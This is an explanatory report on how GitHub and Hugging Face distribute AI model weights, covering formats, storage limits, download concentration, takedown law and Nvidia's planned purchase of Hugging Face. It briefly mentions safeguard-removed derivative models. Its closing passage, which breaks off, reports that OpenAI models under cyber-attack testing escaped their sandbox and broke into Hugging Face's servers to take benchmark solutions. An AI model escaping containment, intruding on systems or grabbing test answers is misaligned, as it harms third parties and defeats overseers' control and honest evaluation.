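# GitHub and Hugging Face as distributors of AI model weights: their role, their legal duties and their use as a point of control

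## What are model weights, and what do GitHub and Hugging Face do with them?

GitHub and Hugging Face are hosting platforms run by private US companies. They store files from outside contributors and offer them for download. GitHub opened in 2008 as a site where programmers share source code and edit it together, and Microsoft bought it in 2018. Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot start-up and later became the main site where developers publish openly released AI models. It now hosts millions of them. People can use files from these sites to run an AI model on their own machines instead of buying access over the internet from a company such as OpenAI or Google.

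Hugging Face hosts most of the models, while GitHub mostly hosts the programs that run, convert and alter them, along with links to the models. An order to remove a model would therefore usually concern Hugging Face, and an order against the tools would usually concern GitHub. No government has made either company responsible for deciding which models may circulate, but each can delete what it hosts. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a study of how such sites govern uploads, Gorwa and Veale (2024) called Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. A chokepoint, or point of control, is a place in a supply chain where one actor's decision affects most of what passes through.

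### Weights and their size

A trained AI model consists mainly of numbers, which developers call weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well enough. The program that runs the model is small by comparison and works with many different models, so a copy of the weights is for practical purposes a copy of the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further.

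The size of a weight file follows from the number of parameters and the space each one takes. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes = 140 GB

Rounding each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, shrinks the same model to about 35 GB. This is called quantization, and it loses some numerical precision and sometimes some quality. Lee, Li and Widder (2026) explain in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, a study of the software that runs models on personal computers, that a model with 7 billion parameters fits in ordinary computer memory at 4 bits per weight. By the same arithmetic, a model of that size shrinks from 14 GB to 3.5 GB.

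A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. A fully open-source model would also include its training code and data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models called open are only open-weight. Not having the training code and data makes it hard to find out how a model came to behave as it does, but is much less of an obstacle to changing it.

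### Derivative models

A derivative model is built from another model's weights. Hugging Face's guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*, lists four kinds: fine-tunes, adapters, quantized versions and merges.

Fine-tuning a model means continuing its training on new examples, usually far fewer than the original developer used. This produces a complete new set of weights, as large as the old one. Merging combines the weights of two or more finished models without further training, for instance by averaging them.

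An adapter stores a small correction to the base model's weights and leaves the originals unchanged. In the most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the correction to a table of weights *W* is the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, which is under 1 per cent as many. An adapter repository usually contains these extra weights and a short configuration file, and the user has to download the base model separately. The uploader can also merge the adapter into the base weights and publish the result. This is more convenient for users, but it redistributes the base model, so the base licence has to permit it. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a teaching guide, recommends that beginners publish only the adapter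 by default.

These methods can also change a model's safeguards. Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, and that tendency is stored in the weights with everything else the model learned. A safeguard-removed model is a derivative altered so that it no longer refuses these requests. Uploaders often label such models "uncensored" or "abliterated".

### From upload to use

Suppose a company has trained the 70-billion-parameter model above and wants to release it on Hugging Face. It creates a repository, which is a versioned folder for the model's files and documentation. It then uploads the weights, along with small files that describe the model's structure and vocabulary.

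Anyone who publishes weights has to choose a file format. For years developers used pickle, a general-purpose Python method whose files can contain commands that run on loading, so a stranger's model could carry malicious code. Hugging Face developed safetensors to prevent this. A safetensors file contains a header of at most 100 MB that describes the tables of weights, followed by the raw numbers, and nothing in it executes. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the site. The format protects the downloader's computer but doesn't restrict what the model can produce.

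People who run models on their own hardware often use a different format, GGUF, which stores the weights and the descriptive data in a single file and supports many levels of quantization. Models can be converted to GGUF and back. Hugging Face's *GGUF* explains how to load a GGUF file into Transformers, the company's programming library, which expands the weights to 32 bits so that they can be trained further. The precision lost in quantization can't be recovered, but a compressed copy can still be used to make another derivative.

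The model card is a text file named README.md that the site displays as the model's front page. It starts with a block of labelled entries that the site uses for search, followed by text on the model's intended uses, limitations and training. The card for camembert-base, the example in Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, lists French as the language, MIT as the licence and OSCAR as the training dataset. Another entry, base_model, names the model a derivative was made from, and Hugging Face uses it to link the two pages. The uploader supplies that entry, so someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave it out.

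The licence sets the terms on which others may copy and modify the model. It may be a standard open-source licence or the developer's own text. Some developers add an acceptable-use policy, which lists things users must not do with the model. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found a card for 498 of them and an explicit licence for 425, but a use policy for only 106. They found no meaningful link between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation.

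To store weights, both platforms build on Git, a program that records every version of every file in a repository. Git works well for text but badly for weights, because copying a repository normally fetches its whole history, including old versions of huge files. The usual remedy is to store the data elsewhere and keep only a small pointer file in the repository. GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage* shows a pointer containing a version line, the size of the real file, and a content hash, which is a short code computed from the file. Exact copies have the same hash, and even a slight change produces a different one. Hugging Face long used the same system, Git LFS, but has since moved to its own, Xet, which Hugging Face's *Xet* describes. The new system divides files into chunks and avoids storing the same chunk twice, so a new version that shares most of its data with an old one uploads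 faster.

Before release, the company may switch on gating, a setting that requires users to log in and accept conditions, or get approval, to download files. Hugging Face's *My-Gated-Model*, an empty demonstration repository, has a public page, but visitors must accept the terms before they can access the files. Users share their username and email address with the uploader. Approval can be automatic for anyone who agrees to share those details, or the uploader can review each request by hand. For Llama 2 in 2023, Hugging Face gave access only to people whose email addresses were on a list from Meta, the model's developer.

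A user with access downloads the files through a browser or, more often, a program that fetches them. The model can then run without a connection to Hugging Face. Few home computers can hold 140 GB in memory, so many users download a quantized version. Hugging Face advises uploaders to put quantized versions in a separate repository with a link to the base model.

Finally, the user needs a program to run the file. A widely used one is llama.cpp, which loads the weights, manages memory and computes the output token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, released it in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA models on an ordinary processor. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls running LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version on his laptop that month and the 13-billion-parameter version the next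 morning. By March 2026, Lee and colleagues had counted 104 model families that llama.cpp could run. Popular desktop programs such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it.

### Why the weights are on one platform and the code on the other

The llama.cpp code is on GitHub, and the models it runs are mostly on Hugging Face. Storage limits explain much of this split. The table gives the current figures from GitHub's documentation, including *Git Large File Storage billing*, and from Hugging Face's *Storage limits*.

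| | GitHub | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file in a repository | Warning above 50 MiB, refusal above 100 MiB | Large files go to separate storage |
| Largest file in separate storage | 2 GB (Free and Pro plans), 4 GB (Team), 5 GB (Enterprise Cloud) | 500 GB, with under 200 GB advised |
| Size of a repository | Ideally under 1 GB; under 5 GB strongly recommended | No limit per repository, but uploads count towards the account's quota |
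| Allowance on a free account | 10 GiB of large-file storage and 10 GiB of downloads a month | Public storage on a "best-effort" basis; 100 GB private |

On a free GitHub account, the company with the 140 GB model would have to split it into at least 70 pieces, and would exceed the storage allowance about thirteen times over. Downloads are a bigger problem because GitHub counts them against the repository owner's allowance, and a single download of the model would use more than a year's free allowance. If the owner has no payment method on file, GitHub then disables large-file storage on the account until the following month. The paid plans' file-size limits of 4 and 5 GB have not kept pace with the growth of models, and date from GitHub's *Increased Git Large File Storage limits* (2020).

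The one real exception is GitHub's "release", a packaged version of a project to which developers can attach files. GitHub sets no limit on a release's total size or on downloads, according to *About releases*. A release can have up to 1,000 files, each under 2 GiB. GitHub's page on large files instead ties the limit per file to the owner's storage plan, which would make it higher for some customers. At 2 GiB per file, the 140 GB model would fit in 66 files and its 4-bit version in 17. A determined uploader could distribute the model this way, but users would have to download the pieces and reassemble them, which they don't have to do themselves on Hugging Face.

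GitHub is a poor place to store large weights, but it works well for small models and adapters. People do use it to host models. Gorwa and Veale describe the copies of DeepNude that users posted there in 2019. DeepNude was a system that made fake nude images from photographs of women.

The two sites also depend on each other. *Add metadata and improve model card*, a proposal by Hugging Face employee nielsr to change one model's page, included a link to the project's GitHub repository and instructions copied from it. llama.cpp has closer ties to Hugging Face. It can load models directly from the site and includes a script that converts Hugging Face's files to GGUF. In February 2026 Gerganov and his core team became Hugging Face employees, so Hugging Face pays the main maintainers of a program hosted on GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

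### Duty, mandate and discretion

Either company can remove a model from its site, whether or not it is required to. People tend to use the term "regulatory mandate" for three quite different situations.

Some legal duties apply to anyone who stores other people's files, including model weights. Many countries give hosts a safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what users upload, often on the condition that they remove unlawful material once somebody informs them of it, a procedure called notice and takedown. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America sent GitHub a takedown request under US copyright law over youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub removed the program, then restored it after a public outcry and, apparently, legal advice that the claim was wrong. The dispute had nothing to do with AI, and any other host of the program could have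 received the same request.

A private host doesn't need a statute to remove lawful content, just as a shop doesn't need one to decline to stock a lawful product. Hugging Face wrote in its first terms of service, from May 2021, "We may remove your Content at any time, at our sole discretion". It required only "a concern" about the content. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges even smaller hosts to enforce their terms proportionately, but the company still largely decides what to forbid beyond what the law prohibits.

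A regulatory mandate here means a task or power assigned by law to control which models circulate. A statute requiring Hugging Face to test every large model before publication would create one. In their legal survey from 2023 and 2024, Gorwa and Veale found no such mandate. They described the platforms as working "in a self-regulatory mode without clear legal or policy guidance", apart from the general rules on hosts' liability.

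It can be hard to tell from outside which of these led to a removal. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that appears to have imitated Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited a clause against political use in the licence of an underlying project. The company published the removal request with parts blacked out, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether it came from the rightsholder, a government or an ordinary user. The consequences of refusing to remove a model also differ. A platform acting at its own discretion can leave the model online without having to explain why. If it ignores a valid notice of unlawful material, it risks losing its safe harbour. Under a mandate, it could be in breach even if nobody had complained.

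## How did distribution come to concentrate on so few platforms?

GitHub was the usual place to host open-source code well before anyone needed to host large model weights. It offered free public repositories built on Git, which many programmers already used, and it made contributing to a stranger's project easy. A contributor copies the project, edits the copy and sends the owner a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes. The owner can discuss and accept it on the same site. As more projects moved to GitHub, programmers came to expect new ones there too, and competitors lost market share. Google closed its hosting service, Google Code, in 2016. AI developers continued to use GitHub. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Stanford count of more than 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020.

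Hugging Face's model hosting grew out of Transformers, its open-source programming library. The company moved away from its original chatbot after the library became more popular. Transformers gave programmers one set of commands for many different models, but they still needed the models' weights. In 2019 Hugging Face began distributing Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 in a form that worked with PyTorch, a common framework for building AI models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025), a study of the site's download records. By 2023, *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández et al., 2023) described the site as becoming the "GitHub of ML [machine learning] models".

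Hugging Face's collection of models has grown about tenfold in three years. Gorwa and Veale reported over 300,000 models for August 2023. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) listed 555,755 on 18 March 2024, and Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found 1.86 million in 2025. According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, the number rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, a net gain of about 2,500 models a day. On 3 September, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Hugging Face had reported 13 million users for 2025 in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026).

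Over the same years, the people making the models changed. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, thousands of hobbyists began to publish adapters for particular artistic styles. Developers outside the top 20 went from about 20 per cent of downloads to more than half. From late 2024, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, took a large share. Each new group published on Hugging Face, so the site kept its position even as far more people began making models.

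### What draws uploaders and users to the same site

The most obvious attraction is free storage and bandwidth, which matters more as models grow. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model people downloaded had 827 million parameters in 2023 and 20.8 billion in 2025. At 16 bits per parameter, that is a rise from about 1.7 GB to 42 GB. If 10,000 people download a 42 GB model, the host has to send out 420 terabytes. A university group that served its own weights would pay for this traffic, and would pay more the more popular its model became. (The median model is still small, at 406 million parameters, so most uploads cost little to serve.)

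Hugging Face charges nothing for ordinary public uploads, and it gives some large publishers extra storage. One of them is Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes training data and unfinished versions of its models as well as the final weights. In August 2026 Ai2 announced that Hugging Face had roughly tripled the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes and relaxed its rate limits (Ai2, 2026). Two petabytes would hold about 14,000 copies of a 140 GB model. Hugging Face can afford this partly because other customers pay. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of about $70 million in annual recurring revenue by 2023, largely from closed, managed versions of the platform. Free hosting keeps those customers looking for models on Hugging Face.

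Software defaults bring in users who never chose a host. A programmer loading a model with the Transformers library normally gives the model's name, which consists of an account and a repository. The library checks the computer for a copy and, if it finds none, downloads one from Hugging Face. The programmer could give a local folder instead, but most example code uses the name, and people copy example code. Many programs therefore contain what are in effect Hugging Face addresses, and moving a model to another host would mean changing every program that refers to it.

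Some of these programs run unattended. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, whose automatic tests download a small Meta model called OPT-125M. AI coding agents now download models too. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year figures, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code produced 67.8 per cent of agent traffic to the site in April 2026, 6.4 per cent in May and 44.4 per cent in July.

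Shared file formats have a less direct effect. Safetensors and GGUF are open, and any host can store files in either. But Hugging Face's conventions for naming and arranging the files in a repository, and for describing the model in accompanying text files, tie these formats to the platform. Programs rely on these conventions. For example, llama.cpp's conversion script, convert_hf_to_gguf.py, expects Hugging Face's layout. A rival host can copy the layout, and its files will work just as well, but it will have to keep up with Hugging Face's changes.

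Formats have also led to the rise of repackagers, who convert other people's models into versions that are easier to run. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The original developers do little of this work. The AI Wire reports that the Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on Hugging Face. Almost all of these conversions would therefore remain if Qwen stopped using the site.

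With 3 million models available, people also need search. Hugging Face lets them filter by task, language and licence, and sort by downloads or likes. People search often because they don't stay with one model for long. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which many developers took up a new model and soon left it for a newer one, and Hugging Face puts the average period of engagement at about six weeks. A high ranking probably also brings further downloads, though none of these studies measures that effect.

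Finally, platforms benefit from a network effect, in which models attract users and users attract more uploaders. Ai2 said it publishes on Hugging Face partly because many people already look for its work there. Chinese companies are stronger evidence of the effect, because they publish there even though China blocks the site and they have a domestic alternative. Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 repositories in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold. They probably did this to reach developers in the rest of the world, who use Hugging Face. Those developers then publish their own versions of the models, which gives other users more reason to start there. By August 2026, the site held 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models.

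### The study of llama.cpp

The best evidence on software defaults comes from an August 2026 study of llama.cpp by Lee and colleagues. To find out who builds this software and who gains from it, they examined the 7,681 pull requests that the project's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026.

They used the files changed in each pull request to tell whether it added support for a kind of chip, added a model, or changed the conversion tools, the server or the core program. To find out whom each contributor worked for, they checked membership of the project's own GitHub organisation, then email addresses, then the employer named on the person's profile, and resolved conflicts by hand. They kept the project's core team separate from other Hugging Face staff even after the company hired the team, so the hiring didn't inflate Hugging Face's numbers. They also read company announcements,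 contributors' blogs and GitHub discussions for evidence of motive.

The share of accepted changes written by individuals without company backing fell from about 65 per cent in the first quarters to about 30 per cent by 2026, as companies and the core team contributed a larger share. Chip makers had a clear reason to contribute, since people buy chips that run models well. By March 2026 the program supported 17 kinds of hardware. The median hardware type had 40 accepted pull requests, compared with 5 for the median model family.

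Model developers contributed very little of the work to support their models in llama.cpp. Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted pull requests, the median developer had written none, and all the developers together accounted for 6.7 per cent of the work on models. The core team did 34.4 per cent and people of unknown affiliation 30.2 per cent. This affects distribution because llama.cpp can't run a model with a new design until somebody adds support for it. Even after a company publishes its weights, people with ordinary computers often have to wait for the maintainers before they can run the model.

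When those maintainers joined Hugging Face in February 2026, Gerganov described the move in his GitHub announcement as formalizing existing cooperation, and the record of changes supports that. Hugging Face's engineers had already contributed the conversion script, the feature that loads models directly from the site, and the code that reads the site's descriptions of models, so the defaults came before the hiring. The study's data end only a month after the hiring, so they can't show whether the team's priorities have changed.

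Lee and colleagues conclude that Hugging Face is on its way to becoming an "obligatory passage point". The sociologist Michel Callon used this term in a 1984 paper on scallop fishing to describe a position that others have to go through to get what they want. Hugging Face hosts the models, shapes the tools that convert them and employs the people who maintain the program that runs them.

The word "approaching" matters because a user can still get a GGUF file elsewhere and open it in llama.cpp, and the program's licence lets anyone publish a version with a different default. The researchers also acknowledge that pull requests measure the work of programmers rather than the behaviour of users. The study shows convincingly how Hugging Face became the easiest place to get files, but it has no data on where llama.cpp users actually get them, so it can't show how far people depend on Hugging Face.

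### How concentrated are the downloads?

A tiny fraction of the models on Hugging Face accounts for nearly all downloads. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035 per cent, drew 80 per cent of downloads. The company's mid-year figures for 2026 show a similar pattern, with 1.5 per cent of repositories, or roughly 44,000, receiving 99.2 per cent of downloads. Among the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026, the top ten had 24.8 per cent of the group's downloads, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

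Hugging Face wrote in its spring report that the 200 most-downloaded models made up 49.6 per cent of all downloads, but this figure looks like a mistake. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for a sample of 2,875 models, which they built by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Hugging Face seems to have mistaken the 200 models taken each week for the whole sample.

Longpre and colleagues have the most careful data. Several of them work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For most comparisons, they also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old, because old models attract so much automated traffic.

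Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and US developers 15.8 per cent, the first time China had been ahead of the United States. Over the whole period the United States was well ahead, with 27.5 per cent against 6.3. Individuals with no stated affiliation had the largest share in the recent data, at 33.8 per cent, followed by international or online groups at 23.8. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest share of any single model, at 2.8 per cent.

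Other sources put China's share for 2025 much higher. Hugging Face puts it at 41 per cent, The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* at 44.2 per cent (against 27.9 for the United States), and Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) at over 45 per cent. Praas and colleagues used the public dashboard that accompanies the Longpre paper. The dashboard relies on Hugging Face's published download numbers and can't remove repeat downloads as the paper does. Leaving them in makes a large difference. The Decoder's table lists 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models, more than Longpre and colleagues counted for all models on the site combined over five years.

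The results also depend on how derivatives are counted. A download of lmstudio-community's conversion of a Qwen model can count toward either lmstudio-community's total or Qwen's. In the 17.1 per cent figure, it counts toward the repackager's, so the figure probably understates how much people use models of Chinese origin. China was ahead of the United States in 2025 in all these sources, but the size of its lead varies with the method.

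### Why download counts mislead

Automated systems account for much of the traffic on Hugging Face. The clearest case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that programs can compare their meaning. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, or about 85 a second, but only 5,156 likes. Many companies build such models into search systems, and a server that starts with an empty disk downloads the model again each time. Of the 25 most-downloaded models on the site, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026, and only one is also among the 25 most liked.

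Download counts can also understate use, because they miss local copies. Programs usually cache downloaded files, so a person who runs the same model every day for a year may appear in the statistics only once. A company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers, or offer it as an online service to millions of customers. Files that people share through other sites or on a hard drive don't appear at all.

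Even simple counts of popular models on Hugging Face conflict. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025. A year later, Hugging Face reported that 85.6 per cent of its 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with at least 200. Lifetime downloads can't go down, and so many popular models are unlikely to have left the site in a year, so the two counts must follow different rules.

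The most popular models are not the ones that worry policymakers most. Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion account for 1 per cent, so a large and capable model can matter a great deal while adding little to the totals. Checking the few hundred most-downloaded repositories would cover most of the traffic on Hugging Face, but much of that traffic is for small, old models used in search and classification.

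### The other hosts

Developers have alternatives to Hugging Face. Linåker and colleagues also name GitHub and ModelScope as places where people release language models. Most of the other platforms serve a narrower audience.

| Host | What it holds | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope, run by Alibaba | Open-weight models of all kinds and datasets, many of them also on Hugging Face | Developers in China |
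| Civitai | Image and video models, especially adapters for styles and characters | Hobbyists and artists who generate images |
| Kaggle, owned by Google | Datasets, programming competitions and some models | Students and data scientists |
| Ollama | A selected list of models, already compressed and packaged for Ollama's own program | People who run models on their own computers |
| Catalogues of Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud services | Selected open-weight models alongside closed ones | Businesses that rent computing power |

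ModelScope is the closest equivalent to Hugging Face, since it takes general uploads and offers similar tools. China blocks Hugging Face, so ModelScope does not face its largest competitor at home. Civitai is strong in one field, image models, because people choosing a model there want to see sample pictures, and Civitai builds its pages around them.

Ollama competes on convenience. A beginner on Hugging Face may find dozens of compressed versions of the same model, while Ollama offers a default version that a single command will download and start. But Ollama's program relies on llama.cpp, and it can also load GGUF files directly from Hugging Face. The cloud catalogues differ more from Hugging Face, because their customers often use a model on the provider's servers and never receive the weights.

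None of the studies discussed here gives Hugging Face's share of all weight distribution. Bhandari and colleagues assumed that the vast majority of publicly available models are on the site, but they didn't test this. Laufer and colleagues call it the largest public repository of models, but its size doesn't establish its share of distribution. To calculate that share, researchers would need download records from ModelScope, Civitai, Ollama and the cloud companies, counted the same way, and an estimate of how many copies people share privately. Hugging Face's lead in general-purpose hosting is clearly large even without that figure, but it's much less certain how many downloads of any particular model happen elsewhere.

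## Who owns the platforms, and what does dependence on them risk?

Microsoft has owned GitHub since 2018, and in September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face. That deal has not closed. If it does, the main host for AI code and the main host for model weights will each belong to a company that sells computing power for AI and publishes its own models.

Microsoft paid $7.5 billion for GitHub, according to AiSeek's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026), and promised to keep it independent and open to all developers. The European Commission looked into whether Microsoft might favour its own programming tools on GitHub. It approved the purchase without conditions in October 2018, reasoning that Microsoft had no incentive to close GitHub off, because developers would move elsewhere. GitHub still hosts the projects of Microsoft's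 competitors, but it is less independent than it was. When its chief executive announced his departure in August 2025, Microsoft named no successor and placed GitHub inside CoreAI, its AI engineering division.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face. About $11.9 billion is cash for shareholders, and up to $1 billion is equity to keep employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automatic summary of Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) concluded in *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision* that Nvidia values the company less for its current business than for its position at the centre of open-source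 AI.

The sale would remove some owners who had a reason to want a neutral platform. Three of Nvidia's competitors, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, invested in Hugging Face's most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). They would receive part of the sale price but would no longer own a share of the site where their customers get models. Nvidia also publishes on the site. Huang, its chief executive, wrote that Nvidia had released more than 500 models and 250 datasets there and was Hugging Face's largest contributor.

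The deal has already survived Jensen Huang's brief departure from Nvidia. Huang resigned on 11 November 2026, and Nvidia gave no reason in its filing. He had been a leading advocate of open models, and Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described Nvidia's strategy as uncertain without him. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded by restating his commitment to open-source AI. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November and he returned on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of 4 December, Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it.

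### What Nvidia promised

Nvidia committed in its SEC filing to keep Hugging Face open to the whole AI industry, to let people continue uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose, and to keep supporting other companies' chips on the platform. In his announcement on Nvidia's official blog, Huang also promised that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on Hugging Face or run models through it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks these promises, notes that Huang's additional promise is not in the filing. It is more than a personal remark because it appeared on the official blog, but Nvidia could drop it more easily than the others.

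None of the four commitments has an end date or a published means of enforcement. Investors may have a claim if a company misleads them in an SEC filing, but the filing gives rival chip makers and model developers no contract to enforce. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that Delangue told CNBC he wanted to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team". Microsoft made a similar promise about GitHub, and GitHub kept its own chief executive for about seven years.

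Nvidia's four commitments concern access, so it could keep them all and still favour its own products in search results and recommendations. With 3 million models on the site, a developer's choice depends heavily on which ones appear first. Nvidia has not said how Hugging Face will rank search results or decide which models to recommend after the sale. A small change in ranking could move many downloads from a competitor's model to one of Nvidia's, even if both remained available.

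Routing raises the same problem. Hugging Face lets people run some models on other companies' servers without downloading them, and it can choose the server for users who express no preference. Huang promised that developers would be able to pick their provider, but he did not say which one they would get by default, and many users never change a default. Nvidia could steer this traffic towards cloud companies that buy its chips.

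The sale would also give Nvidia the site's internal download logs and its staff, which competitors can't easily match. Nvidia could use the logs to see early which models developers were adopting and plan its products accordingly. Delangue said the whole team would join Nvidia, which would include the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program that also runs on chips from Nvidia's rivals. If Nvidia neglected those chips, the program's open licence would allow others to continue the work, but they would have to find new maintainers.

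The promise about uploads is less clear, but it presumably covers only material that Hugging Face's rules allow. The company already removes models under those rules, and Nvidia has not announced that this will stop. If people could upload whatever they chose, Hugging Face could not remove a dangerous model. Nvidia also warned investors in the filing that governments might restrict open-source models and that this could affect the platform.

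### The competition inquiries

In October 2026 the US Justice Department began asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters story based on two people familiar with the matter. According to that story, officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reported that CNBC had separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions. The department declined to comment.

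These questions add to an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. It covers how Nvidia sells chips, whether it put pressure on buyers, its deals, and its stakes in other companies. Officials are also reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured its $20 billion deal with Groq, a chip start-up, to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company.

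The Commission approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub because it thought developers would leave if Microsoft favoured its own tools. That argument is weaker for Hugging Face. Developers can leave it too, but they would have to change every program that fetches models from it by name. Favouritism in ranking is also hard to see from outside, so developers might not know they had a reason to leave.

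France has a separate antitrust investigation of Nvidia. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that openness and neutrality between chip makers will be the central issue in both US and EU reviews of the purchase. As of early December, there were no public reports that the European Commission had opened a review.

The Commission may not have the power to review the deal on its own initiative. Under the EU's main test, at least two of the merging companies must each have more than €250 million in annual EU revenue. An alternative test lowers that figure to €100 million but adds other requirements. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about €130 million, so it would exceed the lower figure only if more than three-quarters of that came from the EU. National authorities can refer smaller deals to the Commission, as Italy did in 2024 when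 Nvidia bought Run:ai, a software company. The Commission approved that purchase without conditions.

### Why merger review doesn't cover dangerous models

US merger law prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the EU applies a similar standard. If an authority finds that a deal would do this, it can try to block it or accept conditions that address the harm. In this case, a condition might require Hugging Face to rank models for AMD chips by the same rules as models for Nvidia chips. Another might bar Nvidia's sales staff from seeing data about competitors' models.

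If Nvidia accepted both conditions, pushing AMD's models down the search results would break the first, but hosting a model that helps users write malware would break neither. Although such a model may harm the public, it doesn't reduce competition between chip makers or model developers, and it would be on the site no matter who owned Hugging Face. A competition authority therefore has no grounds for making Nvidia search for it.

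Merger conditions also apply only to the merging companies, often for a fixed number of years. They would not affect ModelScope or Civitai, so uploaders could easily get around a rule about dangerous models that covered only Hugging Face.

A neutrality condition could even discourage Hugging Face from removing models. If Hugging Face took down a model from one of Nvidia's competitors for safety reasons, the competitor might complain that Nvidia was discriminating against it. The authority could prevent this by exempting removals made under published rules that apply equally to Nvidia's own models. Hugging Face could then remove a dangerous model, but it would still have no duty to do so.

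### The July 2026 intrusion

Depending on one platform also means depending on its security. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Both companies have published accounts of the break-in.

Two AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and took test solutions from its production database (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can attack computer systems. To measure their full ability, it had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and left out the filters that normally block high-risk activity. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in a program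 for installing software. They targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the benchmark, and OpenAI believes that getting those solutions was their only goal.

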